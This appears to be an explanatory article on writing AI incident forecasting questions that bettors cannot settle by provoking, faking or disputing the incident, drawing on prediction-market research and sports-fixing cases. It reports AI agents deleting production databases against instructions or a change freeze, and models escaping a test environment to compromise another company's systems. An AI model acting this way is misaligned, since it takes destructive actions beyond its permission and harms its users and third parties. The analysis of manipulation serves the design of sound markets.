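# How to write AI incident forecasting questions that participants cannot settle by causing the incident

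## What an AI incident question is, and three ways to cheat on one

A forecasting platform is a website where people estimate the chance of future events, for money or points. An *incident question* is a forecasting question that resolves Yes if an AI system fails or causes harm in a stated way by a stated date, and No otherwise. Its *operator* is the platform or organiser that writes the question, lists it and rules on it. The operator rules according to the *resolution criteria*, the written conditions for a Yes or a No, and usually relies on a *resolution source*, the record or body whose statement decides whether events met those conditions. A *participant* is any human or AI agent who trades or earns a score on the question.

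Insurers, regulators and companies that deploy AI would like a running estimate of how likely a particular failure is, and a good incident question could supply one. But ordinary users can cause many AI failures, so a participant could bet on one and then cause it.

### Contracts, prices and points

Where participants use money, they trade contracts. Robinhood's customer guide *How event contracts work* describes the common form, in which every contract has a Yes side and a No side, prices run from 1 cent to 99 cents, and the side that proves right receives $1. If Yes costs 70 cents, No costs about 30. In an example from the law firm Dechert's briefing *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a participant pays 75 cents for Yes on whether more than eight inches of snow will fall on New York City on a given day. Ten inches fall, so the contract pays $1, a gain of 25 cents. With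 seven inches, the participant would have lost the 75 cents.

People read the price as a probability because participants buy whichever contract they expect to profit from. A participant who puts the chance of the event at *q* expects a Yes contract to return *q* dollars on average, so they have reason to buy Yes when its price is below *q* dollars and No when the Yes price is above it. These purchases move the price until the two sides balance. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) treat a contract price of 62 cents as the market's aggregate judgement that the event has a 62% chance.

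This reading is only approximate. The economist Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that when traders disagree and don't mind risk, the price only partly reveals what they believe. Suppose each trader stakes the same sum. Every Yes contract is matched with a No contract, so at a price of 70 cents the Yes side puts up 70% of the money. That means 70% of the traders think the chance is above 70%, but their average belief could be anywhere between 49% and 91%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that the price is usually close to the average belief across a broad class of models. Macey and Enriques cite an analysis of more than 300,000 contracts on the US exchange Kalshi, in which prices were informative but cheap contracts won substantially less often than their prices implied. Many incident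 questions are long shots, so their prices are probably a little too high even when nobody cheats.

Other platforms use points in place of money. Participants state a probability, and the operator scores it once the outcome is clear. A common scoring rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the answer turns out to be Yes and 0.01 if it turns out to be No. The rule is appealing because it rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

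The argument assumes that the forecaster cannot change *q*, just as the argument about prices does. A participant who can cause the event can forecast 99%, cause it, and get a nearly perfect score of 0.0001. That score is valuable where points bring rank, reputation or prize money.

### What counts as an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor of AI failures. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event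 that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so is a "hazard".

The European Union's AI Act sets a higher bar for a "serious incident". *Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition.

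Neither definition depends on motive. Under the OECD's, harm from "use" of the system counts whether the user was careless, unlucky or trying to cause it. The AI Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but its definition of a serious incident doesn't use the term. This makes sense for regulators, who want to hear about harm whoever is to blame. But a prediction market pays $1 per contract when the harm occurs, and an operator who copies either definition into the resolution criteria will count deliberate failures along with accidental ones.

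Participants can often make an AI product fail deliberately with little money or effort, whereas they cannot cause an earthquake and would struggle to swing a national election. AI products are sold to the public, take instructions in plain language, and act with whatever passwords and permissions the user gives them. They also behave inconsistently, so a participant can repeat a task until the product fails. If an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 200 attempts on average, the chance of at least one such mistake in 1,000 attempts is above 99%.

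### A first draft about a coding agent

An invented example of an AI incident question is "Will an AI coding agent delete a company's production database before 31 March 2027?" A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software for its user, often with access to the user's files and cloud accounts. A production database is the live one that customers depend on, not a test copy. A hurried operator might add only one line of criteria, saying that the question resolves Yes if credible media report that such a deletion took place before the date, and No otherwise.

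The subject is reasonable because agents have done this. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from Replit wiped a live database during a test by the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite a freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for rental businesses, lost its production database and backups. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted both with one call to the firm's cloud provider. The entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), classes this as an AI incident because it harmed property and the communities that relied on the service. Whether it would count as "serious harm to property" under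 the AI Act is debatable. Both deletions were reportedly accidents, and in both cases the press relied on the affected user's account.

Suppose that Yes trades at 40 cents and a participant buys 1,000 contracts for $400. The participant registers a company, puts up a simple booking page with a production database behind it, and signs up a few friends as customers. The participant then gives a coding agent full administrator rights, keeps no backups, and asks the agent to clear out everything that looks unused. If the agent is too careful to delete the tables, the participant tells it to. The participant then posts screenshots online, complaining about the deletion, and calls a technology reporter who remembers PocketOS. If the story runs before the deadline, the contracts pay $1,000, because the draft's conditions are all met by a credible report that an AI coding agent deleted a company's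 production database.

To *provoke* an incident is to cause it, directly or through others, in order to profit from the question, as this participant did. An *organic incident* is one that would have happened even if the question had not existed.

The shell company is useful to a cheat because its owner has nothing to lose. *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov, 2026) gives the example of a basketball player whose team pays a $50,000 bonus for scoring 20 points or more, and who also holds a contract that pays out if the score falls short. While the contract pays less than $50,000, it works as a hedge and the player still does better by scoring, but above that amount the player does better by missing. PocketOS was like a player with a large bonus. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage and the loss of customer records, and a few hundred dollars from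 a bet would not have made up for that. An empty company's database is worth nothing to its owner, so even a small bet can make deleting it profitable.

Ledgerwood and colleagues also point out that the people able to influence an event vary by contract and are hard to identify, especially if a third party holds the bet and secretly pays them. An investigator looking into trades in a listed company's shares at least knows to start with the chief executive, the finance chief and the general counsel. For the coding-agent question, anyone who can pay for an agent and rent a server is a suspect.

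### Causing the event, the report or the ruling

The participant in the example carried out a real deletion, but could have faked the screenshots with less effort. Macey and Enriques write that certain contracts tempt people to influence an event's "occurrence, description, or settlement". For an incident question, these are three separate ways to get a dishonest Yes.

Causing the event is the route above. The deletion is genuine, and no amount of fact-checking will show otherwise.

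A participant can cause a false report of a deletion without deleting anything, and the question can still resolve Yes if the resolution source accepts the report. The OECD's monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the results into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and the OECD states that it does not independently verify the information. That is a fair way to follow trends, but if an operator made the monitor the resolution source, a participant who got a few editors to publish a false story would have a good chance of a Yes.

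Influencing the ruling means swaying whoever decides the question, whether or not the event happened. The participant might argue that a test copy was "production", or that a script with a chatbot attached was an "agent", or might have a friend among the people who decide. People can dispute a ruling even when they agree on the facts. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* describes plaintiffs who had bet that the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy disclosed that it had, but the market resolved No by a vote, after the platform added language about when the confirmation had to appear. The complaint is about the platform's conduct, not a rival bettor's, but it shows that a lot of money can depend on how a sentence is interpreted.

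Macey and Enriques describe how the law of financial markets divides manipulation into three types. Information-based manipulation is lying to move a price, as when someone buys a stock, talks it up with false claims and sells. Trade-based manipulation uses the trades themselves to mislead, for example by placing large orders and cancelling them. *Action-based manipulation* changes the underlying event or asset, as when a trader who has bet against a company burns down its warehouse.

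Provoking an incident is action-based manipulation. This is rare in stock markets because one trader can rarely do enough damage to change the fortunes of a large company, but a yes/no contract may depend on a much smaller event. Trade-based manipulation is less of a worry here because the contract settles at $0 or $1 depending on what happened, so a trader who has pushed the price to an unrealistic level usually loses money.

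A false report fits the information-based category. A liar in the stock market has to sell before the truth comes out, but on a loosely written incident question the lie can settle the contract, so the liar doesn't need to find a buyer. Pressure on the ruling doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. Macey and Enriques treat it as closely related to action-based manipulation, comparing it to futures traders who move the price at which their contracts settle.

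Their remedy is for exchanges to presume against listing contracts whose outcome a participant can materially influence. Their examples of "sabotage-payoff contracts", such as one on whether a given website will go down on a given date, closely resemble the coding-agent question. An exchange could still list such a contract if objective criteria, independent verification, exclusion of some participants, position limits or other safeguards removed the influence. Whether an incident question should be asked therefore depends a good deal on how well it is written.

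### Why elicited failures are not all fraud

Disqualifying every failure that someone was trying to get is a problem, because many people try to make AI systems fail, most of them for good reasons. An *elicited output* is any output or action of a model that someone set out to obtain, for whatever reason. Developers employ testers to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model before its release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid outsiders for prompts that defeat their models' safeguards. Journalists push chatbots into bad behaviour in order to write about it. The European Commission's text of the AI Act defines a category for testing systems in real-world conditions outside the laboratory.

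Testing can also cause real, unintended harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to European regulators. The break-in should count on a question about AI systems breaking into other companies' computers, because it was organic: it had nothing to do with anyone's bet. But a clause against "failures that arise during testing" would exclude it.

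Lemkin's case is similar on a smaller scale. The user was running an experiment, but its purpose was not to cause a deletion. An honest tester may also happen to hold Yes contracts, and might then struggle to say which motive came first. The operator sees only a transcript and a deleted database, which can look identical whether the user was a researcher, a reporter or the owner of 1,000 contracts.

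## Cases in which bettors produced the outcome

There is apparently no documented case of someone provoking an AI failure to win a bet. The closest case is a market on whether an AI agent would sue a human, where a human could do nearly all the work of bringing the suit. Sport has a longer record of bettors producing the outcome, including cases that led to criminal convictions. On prediction markets, most cases so far are suspicious wins that nobody has tied to a culprit.

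### A lawsuit that anyone could file

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans watch, opened in late January 2026. Within days, the cryptocurrency prediction market Polymarket was taking bets on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by 28 February. The market-data site Struct lists 1,372 traders and a volume of about $663,000 for the question.

The plaintiff had to be an AI agent "associated with Moltbook" that brought a claim against a human in a US court. A person or company could also bring the suit "explicitly on behalf of an AI agent", as long as the court papers clearly named the agent as plaintiff or as the party with the real interest. The court didn't have to recognise the agent as a person, and the suit would count even if a judge dismissed it the next day.

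So anyone with an agent and a filing fee could produce a Yes. Getting an agent onto Moltbook was easy. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents, and that one Wiz researcher had told his own agent to register a million users. The terms excluded humans posing as agents, unless court records or credible reporting confirmed that the plaintiff was an AI system, but the same researcher said that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given Moltbook post.

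A US federal court charges about $400 to open a civil case, and small-claims courts generally charge less. Yellow's *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* gave an early price of nearly 45 cents for Yes. At that price, 10,000 contracts would have cost about $4,500 and returned $10,000 if the market resolved Yes, although an order of that size might well have pushed the price up. Yellow took the price as a sign of unease about autonomous agents, but a trader who had read the terms could have bought Yes without sharing that unease.

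Some kind of lawsuit did appear. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026), published on 2 February, describes what looked like a suit against a human and calls it a stunt, because an agent has no legal personality and can't sue in its own right. It names neither the court nor the person who filed. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* describes a viral post in which an agent said it had sued its owner over unpaid overtime and emotional distress, but the post doesn't show that a suit was filed. Yes last traded at about 99.9 cents on Polymarket, so traders had almost no doubt about the result.

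A trader could easily have caused the outcome, but no public evidence identifies the filer or connects them to a trader. The filer may have wanted only attention. Artificial Lawyer points out that some people had set up their Moltbook agents to do shocking things that others would screenshot and share.

### One pitch at a time

US sportsbooks take bets on single baseball pitches. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) against two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, describes two kinds of bet. One paid if a given pitch was a ball (a pitch outside the strike zone that the batter doesn't swing at) or hit the batter. The other depended on whether the pitch was faster or slower than a stated speed, such as 94.95 miles per hour. The pitcher controls both outcomes almost completely, and a single ball does his team little harm because a batter needs four to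 walk to first base.

Prosecutors alleged that Clase began telling bettors in May 2023 what he was about to throw. On 7 June that year, the bettors won about $58,000 by betting that one pitch would be both slow and a ball. In May 2025, two bettors lost about $4,000 when a batter swung at a pitch that Clase had thrown outside the zone, turning it into a strike. Ortiz joined in June 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (2025). He and Clase allegedly each received bribes of $5,000 for one pitch and $7,000 for another. According to the indictment, the bettors won at least $450,000 in total.

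The sportsbook FanDuel exposed the scheme by flagging unusual bets on a pitch that Ortiz threw on 27 June 2025, and Major League Baseball (MLB) began investigating within days. By then the alleged fixing had gone on for more than two years, as the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) complained in a letter to the league. Nobody on the field had reported a problem. Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026) reports that a catcher who caught seven of the disputed pitches testified that he saw nothing unusual about them. The prosecutor answered that a fixed pitch can also be strategically sound.

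On 7 December 2026, the jury convicted Clase of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, honest services fraud, sports bribery and money laundering. It convicted Ortiz of money laundering only, as ABC News' *Cleveland Guardians pitcher Emmanuel Clase found guilty of rigging pitches* (2026) reports. The jury acquitted Ortiz of the fraud and bribery conspiracies, so the claim that he agreed to fix pitches remains an allegation. The judge has not yet set a sentencing date.

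Defence lawyers asked why the pitchers would risk lucrative careers for a few thousand dollars, and an operator might fairly ask the same about an AI company's employees. The prosecution replied that Clase had less than $3,500 in the bank, owed $62,000 on a credit card, and could be a hero to his friends without spending his own money. According to JC Post's *MLB scandal* (2026), several small-time gamblers testified that Clase passed his tips to three members of his inner circle, so some of the winners were friends of friends. An operator who checked only Clase's salary, or only his own bets, would have thought him safe.

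MLB (2025) announced on 10 November 2025, the day after prosecutors unsealed the charges, that sportsbooks covering more than 98% of the US market would cap bets on individual pitches at $200 and exclude them from parlays, which combine several bets and pay more because all of them must win. MLB reasoned that a single player can determine the result of a pitch, which may make no difference to the game, whereas most bets on a player depend on several events and more than one person.

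The $200 cap would have made this scheme harder but not impossible. The indictment describes two bettors putting about $13,000 on one of Ortiz's pitches and getting back about $26,000. Under the cap, they would have needed about 65 bets to stake that much. They could have spread these among friends, and one bettor had already got someone else to open an extra account for him. But each additional person would take a share of the money and might reveal the scheme.

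### Leaving early and overstepping

Jontay Porter, a reserve for the Toronto Raptors basketball team, could guarantee a low score by leaving a game early, though he could not guarantee a high one. Sportsbooks offered "under" bets on Porter, which paid if his points, rebounds or other totals stayed below a stated number. He left after a few minutes on 26 January 2024, citing an eye injury, and again on 20 March, saying he felt ill. Before the second game, a bettor staked $80,000 on a parlay of unders that would have won $1.1 million.

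The sportsbook froze that bet, and betting companies and a monitoring firm alerted the National Basketball Association (NBA). The league banned Porter for life in April 2024. In July he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and said he did it to get out of gambling debts. For the following season, the league's betting partners stopped offering unders on players with two-way or ten-day contracts, who are among the lowest paid in the league and so have less to lose.

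This remedy targets bets that pay when someone performs badly, and a Yes bet on an incident question is one. Even a user who doesn't know how to make a coding agent write better software can easily make it write worse software.

An older case gives a rough price for a deliberate mistake. In August 2010 an undercover reporter from the British newspaper the News of the World, posing as the front man for a gambling syndicate, paid the sports agent Mazhar Majeed £150,000. In return Majeed told him exactly when Pakistan's bowlers would deliver three no-balls in a Test match against England at Lord's. A no-ball is an illegal delivery, in this case because the bowler stepped over the line, and it gives the batting side one run. All three came when Majeed had promised. Much of the money was for proof that Majeed controlled the players, with larger fixes supposedly to follow, so the three no-balls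 alone were worth less than £150,000 to a bettor.

In November 2011 a London jury found the captain, Salman Butt, and the bowler Mohammad Asif guilty of conspiring to cheat at gambling and to accept corrupt payments. Majeed and a second bowler, Mohammad Amir, had pleaded guilty, and all four went to prison or youth detention. The International Cricket Council had already banned the three players for at least five years. Television commentators remarked on how far Amir overstepped the line on one of his no-balls, but it would have passed for a bad delivery if the newspaper had not filmed Majeed predicting it.

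### A thermometer at a Paris airport

Polymarket runs daily markets on the temperature in Paris. It reportedly settled them on one sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport, belonging to the national weather service, Météo-France (Euronews, 2026). On 6 April 2026 the sensor's reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, while other sources showed no such jump. It jumped again on 15 April. DL News reported that both spikes came in the evening and soon subsided.

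Anyone who could reach the instrument with a source of heat could have done this. Members of a French weather forum suggested a battery-powered hairdryer, though KEYT, carrying a CNN report, noted that the cause was unconfirmed. The equipment would be cheap, but tampering with a weather station beside a major airport carries a risk of prosecution. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one trader bet $119 on the second day and made a profit of $21,398. This implies a price of about half a cent per contract, so traders had considered the outcome almost impossible. For the first day, KEYT reported winnings of $14,000, while Euronews reported almost €30,000.

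Traders and amateur meteorologists noticed the readings before any authority acted publicly. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the contracts drew roughly $1.4 million in bets, with more than double the usual volume on each day. Météo-France examined the data, inspected the station and complained to the airport police, citing physical findings on one of its instruments. The trader deleted the account. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* (2026) described the investigation as still open in July, so the tampering remains a suspicion, though a well-supported one.

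If someone did heat the sensor in Paris, they changed the temperature record but not the weather. The Roosevelt Institute describes something similar in a market on when Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. Polymarket relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank. Just before the market resolved, a member of the think tank's staff allegedly altered the map to suggest, against the other evidence, that the city had fallen. More than $1.3 million was at stake, and some traders may have made returns of over 33,000%. In both cases, cheating required access to just one source, and apparently anyone could approach the thermometer.

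### Words, streams and objects thrown on court

Some outcomes are so easy to produce that people do it as a joke. During an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, mentioned that people were betting on what he would say. He then read out a list of the words they had bet on, and some of those bets won. Armstrong had no reported stake in the market and acted openly. Traders on the other side still lost money, and anyone who had taken the earlier prices as a forecast of Coinbase's business concerns had learned nothing from them. The Roosevelt Institute also reports that a song reached the top of Spotify's charts through fraudulent streams, allegedly arranged by bettors to win their bets. The fraud targeted the platform's popularity count and was detected only after the song had climbed.

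A single spectator can settle other bets. In the summer of 2025, people began throwing sex toys onto the court at games in the WNBA, the top US women's basketball league. Polymarket opened a market on whether it would happen again by that Friday. City AM's *WNBA sex toy incidents fuel crypto prediction boom for Polymarket* reported that the market put the chance at 50%, with over £100,000 in bets. Anyone with a ticket could make the market resolve Yes, at the risk of arrest. Sportico's *The sex toys are a red herring* describes an anonymous user who bet $13,044 at 5:30 one evening that it would happen that night. It did a few hours later, and the user made more than $6,000. Sportico wondered whether the user was the thrower but had no evidence of it. The stake and profit imply that the user paid nearly 70 cents a share, so other traders already thought another incident was likely.

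Snopes' *Did a Super Bowl ‘Streaker’ Win $374K on Prop Bet?* found little evidence for a story that a man who ran onto the field at a Super Bowl had bet $50,000 that somebody would do so and won about $375,000. Polymarket has since offered bets of this kind. Struct's *Euro finals pitch invader* gives the terms of one on the final of the 2024 European football championship, in which any spectator could produce a Yes by entering the field during play. Only about $13,000 was traded, too little to tempt many people to risk arrest. A similar market, described in Struct's *Will there be a streaker at Super Bowl LIX*, reached $86,000.

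### How AI incidents compare

Each of these outcomes depended on something small, such as one court filing, one pitch or one temperature reading. The coding-agent question covers every company in the world for months, and one deletion anywhere is enough for a Yes, so its breadth makes cheating easier. Clase had to throw the right pitch at the right moment, and his friends lost their money when the batter swung. A participant with a coding agent can choose the company and the day, and can try again if the agent deletes nothing.

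In every case, one person could produce the outcome. In baseball, everyone also knew who that person was, and most of the sporting remedies depend on this. The league has a list of its pitchers, forbids them to bet on their own games and restricts their phone use while they play. When FanDuel flagged a pitch, investigators knew whose phone to seize. Employees of AI companies are in a comparable position, and the Roosevelt Institute mentions that OpenAI fired one for betting on markets related to the company. But most people who could make a coding agent delete a database, like the ticket-holders at a WNBA game, have no employer or league watching over them. Unlike the ticket-holders, they number in the millions and can act remotely.

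Causing an AI incident also tends to carry less personal risk than fixing a sporting event. Porter lost his career, and a pitch invader at least faces arrest, but someone who wrecks their own test company may risk little more than a closed account. Provoking a death or a power cut would take far more resources and carry severe penalties, so the sporting cases are a poor guide to questions about disasters. An AI incident can also be easier to keep secret, because a participant who owns both the contracts and the coding agent doesn't have to write to anyone. The bettors in the baseball case had to pay a pitcher, which left a trail of messages and transfers. Prosecutors showed the jury a text in which Ortiz's wife told him to delete all the evidence.

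The fixed pitches and Porter's exits looked normal, and people discovered them because of the betting. The catcher's testimony suggests that watching the game more closely would probably not have helped. The Paris readings looked abnormal only because other thermometers gave different readings. A deleted database has no equivalent to compare it with, and coding agents do delete databases by accident. An operator who wants to catch a provoked deletion will therefore have to rely heavily on who bet, how much and when. On an anonymous platform, that information may lead only to an account that its owner has since deleted.

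## What provocation does to the price

Participants who suspect that someone will provoke the incident have reason to buy Yes even if they trust the AI system completely. The price then measures both the *organic probability*, which is the chance that organic incidents alone will meet the resolution criteria, and the chance that somebody will provoke an incident.

### Two probabilities in one price

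Call the organic probability *o*, and let *m* be the chance that someone provokes the incident when none occurs organically. The question resolves Yes if an organic incident occurs, which has probability *o*, or if none occurs and someone provokes one, which has probability (1 − *o*)*m*. If the price equals the chance of a Yes, then

price = *o* + (1 − *o*)*m*.

Suppose a version of the coding-agent question names a single product, its organic probability is 5%, and Yes trades at 30 cents. Then *m* is (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.26, and most of the price comes from the chance that someone cheats.

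That 30% forecast may be perfectly calibrated. Out of 100 such questions, about 30 would resolve Yes, as the price implied, but only five of those would involve an incident that no participant provoked. An insurer who read 30% as the rate of accidents would overestimate it sixfold, and the mistake would not show up in the platform's track record.

The insurer also cannot reliably correct the price for cheating. Rearranging the formula gives *o* = (price − *m*) / (1 − *m*), so at a price of 30 cents, an *m* of 0.20 implies an organic probability of 12.5%, while an *m* of 0.30 implies zero. Nobody can estimate the chance of a secret plot that precisely. Estimating *m* from *o* is much easier, because a rough idea of *o* is enough. At the same price, if *o* is between 2% and 10%, *m* is between 0.22 and 0.29.

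Provocation also makes the price less responsive to real news. If the product gets worse and its organic probability doubles from 5% to 10%, the price in a market without provocation doubles too. With *m* at 0.26, the price rises only from 30 cents to about 34, a change that a reader could easily mistake for noise.

### Pushing the price and leaving the event alone

Most research on manipulated prediction markets concerns trade-based manipulation, such as a campaign buying contracts on its own candidate to make the candidate look stronger. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, took a standard model of informed trading and added a trader who wants the price at a particular level. Other traders don't know that level, but they allow for the bias they expect, so on average that bias has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's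 target can even make prices more accurate, because traders who become informed can profit from the manipulator's bad trades.

In earlier laboratory markets, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter paid some traders extra for a high price. The other traders expected the biased offers and adjusted the prices they would accept, and the market stayed as accurate as before. But Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could mislead people who relied on it for forecasts.

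Evidence from large election markets suggests that manipulation moves prices only briefly. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) studied two attacks on the contract for George W. Bush's re-election on the TradeSports exchange. On 15 October 2004, a single investor's sales drove the price from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within five minutes of the attack's start, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level, and the investor would have lost more than a tenth of the stake by buying back at once. The effect of a smaller attack in September lasted about 45 minutes. They also made random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000, equal to about 2% of the presidential market's volume, and prices typically recovered within a few hours. In the New York betting markets of 1880 to 1944, where party operatives bet openly, recovery took days.

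A much larger experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), found more lasting effects. It covered 817 markets on Manifold, a platform that mainly uses play money. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each market to a Yes purchase that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a No purchase that lowered it by 5, or no trade. The resulting 10-point gap between the Yes and No groups was still about 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after 30 days. After 60 days, other traders had reversed only 41% of the original price change in markets that were still open, or 44% if resolved markets are included.

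Prices recovered faster in busier markets. They recovered by 33% in a week where the number of traders was above the median, compared with 17% elsewhere. Prices on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, recovered by 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, but that difference was only weakly significant. A follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars found broadly similar results over six days.

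The two sets of findings can be reconciled. A 44-point crash without any news gives other traders a reason to buy, whereas a 5-point move looks like somebody's honest opinion. The Manifold markets were also small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 in play money to move. Deeper markets would probably resist manipulation better. But a market on incidents involving one AI product is likely to resemble a Manifold market more than a presidential election market, so an operator shouldn't count on a correction within the hour.

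The effect on the price also depends on how the other traders behave. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market in which one biased trader had a large budget. The distortion was temporary, but it was larger and lasted longer when the other traders followed the price or learned slowly.

### Why informed traders stop correcting the price

In all of this work, the manipulator could move the price but could not influence the event. Suppose somebody pushes Yes from 5 cents to 30 on our single-product question and doesn't plan to delete anything. A trader who knows the organic probability is 5% can buy No at 70 cents. That contract has a 95% chance of paying $1, so the expected profit is 25 cents. Trades like this bring the price back down.

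Now suppose that the buyer of Yes intends to delete a database. The same trader makes the same purchase for the same reasons and loses all 70 cents. The trade is worthwhile only if the chance of provocation is below about 26%. To estimate that chance, the trader needs to know who has bet and what they intend to do, and knowing how reliable the product is doesn't help. A trader who learned of the plot would profit by buying Yes, which would push the price even further from the organic probability.

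The possibility of provocation may also make ordinary price manipulation more effective. A large Yes purchase could come from someone who plans to cause the incident, so cautious traders will hesitate to bet against it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, the more traders revised their beliefs to match the price, the less prices recovered from manipulation, and prices did not recover when traders adopted the price completely. A trader with no plan to cause the incident could buy Yes, let others suspect a plot, and then sell to them.

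### When employees bet on their own project

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) appears to be the earliest formal analysis of the problem. In its model, the traders are employees who bet on whether their company will finish a project by a deadline. They start with different opinions, receive different private information, and dislike risk. Each one chooses how much to bet and how much effort to put into helping or sabotaging the project. Effort costs money, each additional unit costs more than the last, and sabotage costs the same as help. Everyone knows that the others can interfere too.

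In equilibrium, optimists bet on success and work for it, while pessimists bet on failure and work against it. Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted. The rest changes the project's chances of success, even if the manager opened the market only to learn about the project.

The direction of the remaining push depends on the odds. The model measures effort by its effect on the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. One unit of effort raises a probability of 30% to about 54%, but a probability of 5% to only about 13%. The same effort therefore matters more to the trader whose estimate is closer to 50%, who is the optimist when success is unlikely. If the two traders are equally cautious, the remaining push is towards success when the price is below 50 cents and towards failure when it is above.

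Many incident questions are unlikely to resolve Yes, so the model predicts a net push towards Yes. The real push is probably stronger than the model implies, because causing an incident is easier than preventing one. One participant can delete a database in an afternoon, but a participant holding No can't stop every other user's agent from deleting one.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the price equals the chance of the event given all the traders' information and manipulation, the same mixture as in the formula above. They warn that this result depends on the convenient assumption that a trader's willingness to gamble a given sum does not change with wealth. Under other assumptions about attitudes to risk, they expect manipulation to bias the price as a measure of probability. They also assume that no trader's order moves the price, which is doubtful for someone placing a large bet before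 a planned deletion.

### When the bettors also vote

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) uses a small game to show when such a price remains informative. Two players, Alice and Bob, each receive a private signal, 0 or 1, about the quality of something, such as a course they have both taken. Alice can then trade with an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price, and the price starts at 50 cents. Bob may get a chance to trade after her, and Alice knows the probability that he will. Both then vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes in dollars. A player who has traded chooses the more profitable vote. If Bob has not traded, he votes according to his signal.

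If Alice has raised the price, she votes 1 whatever her signal was, because a higher result pays her more. Bob can work this out from the price before he trades. Under the logarithmic pricing formula, if Alice stops between 50 and 80 cents, Bob does best to push the price to $1 and vote 1 as well. If she stops above 80 cents, raising the price further would earn him too little, so he does better by moving it back to 50 cents and voting 0.

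When Bob is likely to trade, Alice therefore sets the price at 80 cents, or at 20 cents if she thinks his signal is probably 0. Either price leaves Bob just enough profit to go along with her. They collude without communicating, and the final price matches the result exactly but provides almost no information about the course.

When Bob almost certainly won't trade and will vote honestly, Alice has to predict his vote. Her price is then an honest estimate of the result, though the result still includes her own self-interested vote. In one example using a quadratic formula (a relative of the Brier score), Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal is 1, and the price is informative only if the chance that Bob trades is below about 5%.

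In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, a fuller version of their work, Chakraborty and Das point out that traders are sometimes well informed because they have power over the outcome. For example, an engineer who maintains a coding agent knows its failure rate and can also change it.

In the game, prices stay informative when the people who decide the outcome mostly don't trade. This is less reassuring for AI incidents than it seems, even though very few users of coding agents will ever bet on one. The game averages the votes, so Bob's honest vote limits what Alice can do. On the coding-agent question, one deletion is enough to settle the outcome, even though millions of users delete nothing.

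### Five-minute bets on bitcoin

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) contains the best measurements of traders apparently controlling what they bet on. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window was at least as high as at the start. The contract settled on a combined price from many exchanges, so a trader who held it could buy or sell bitcoin in the last few seconds to change the result.

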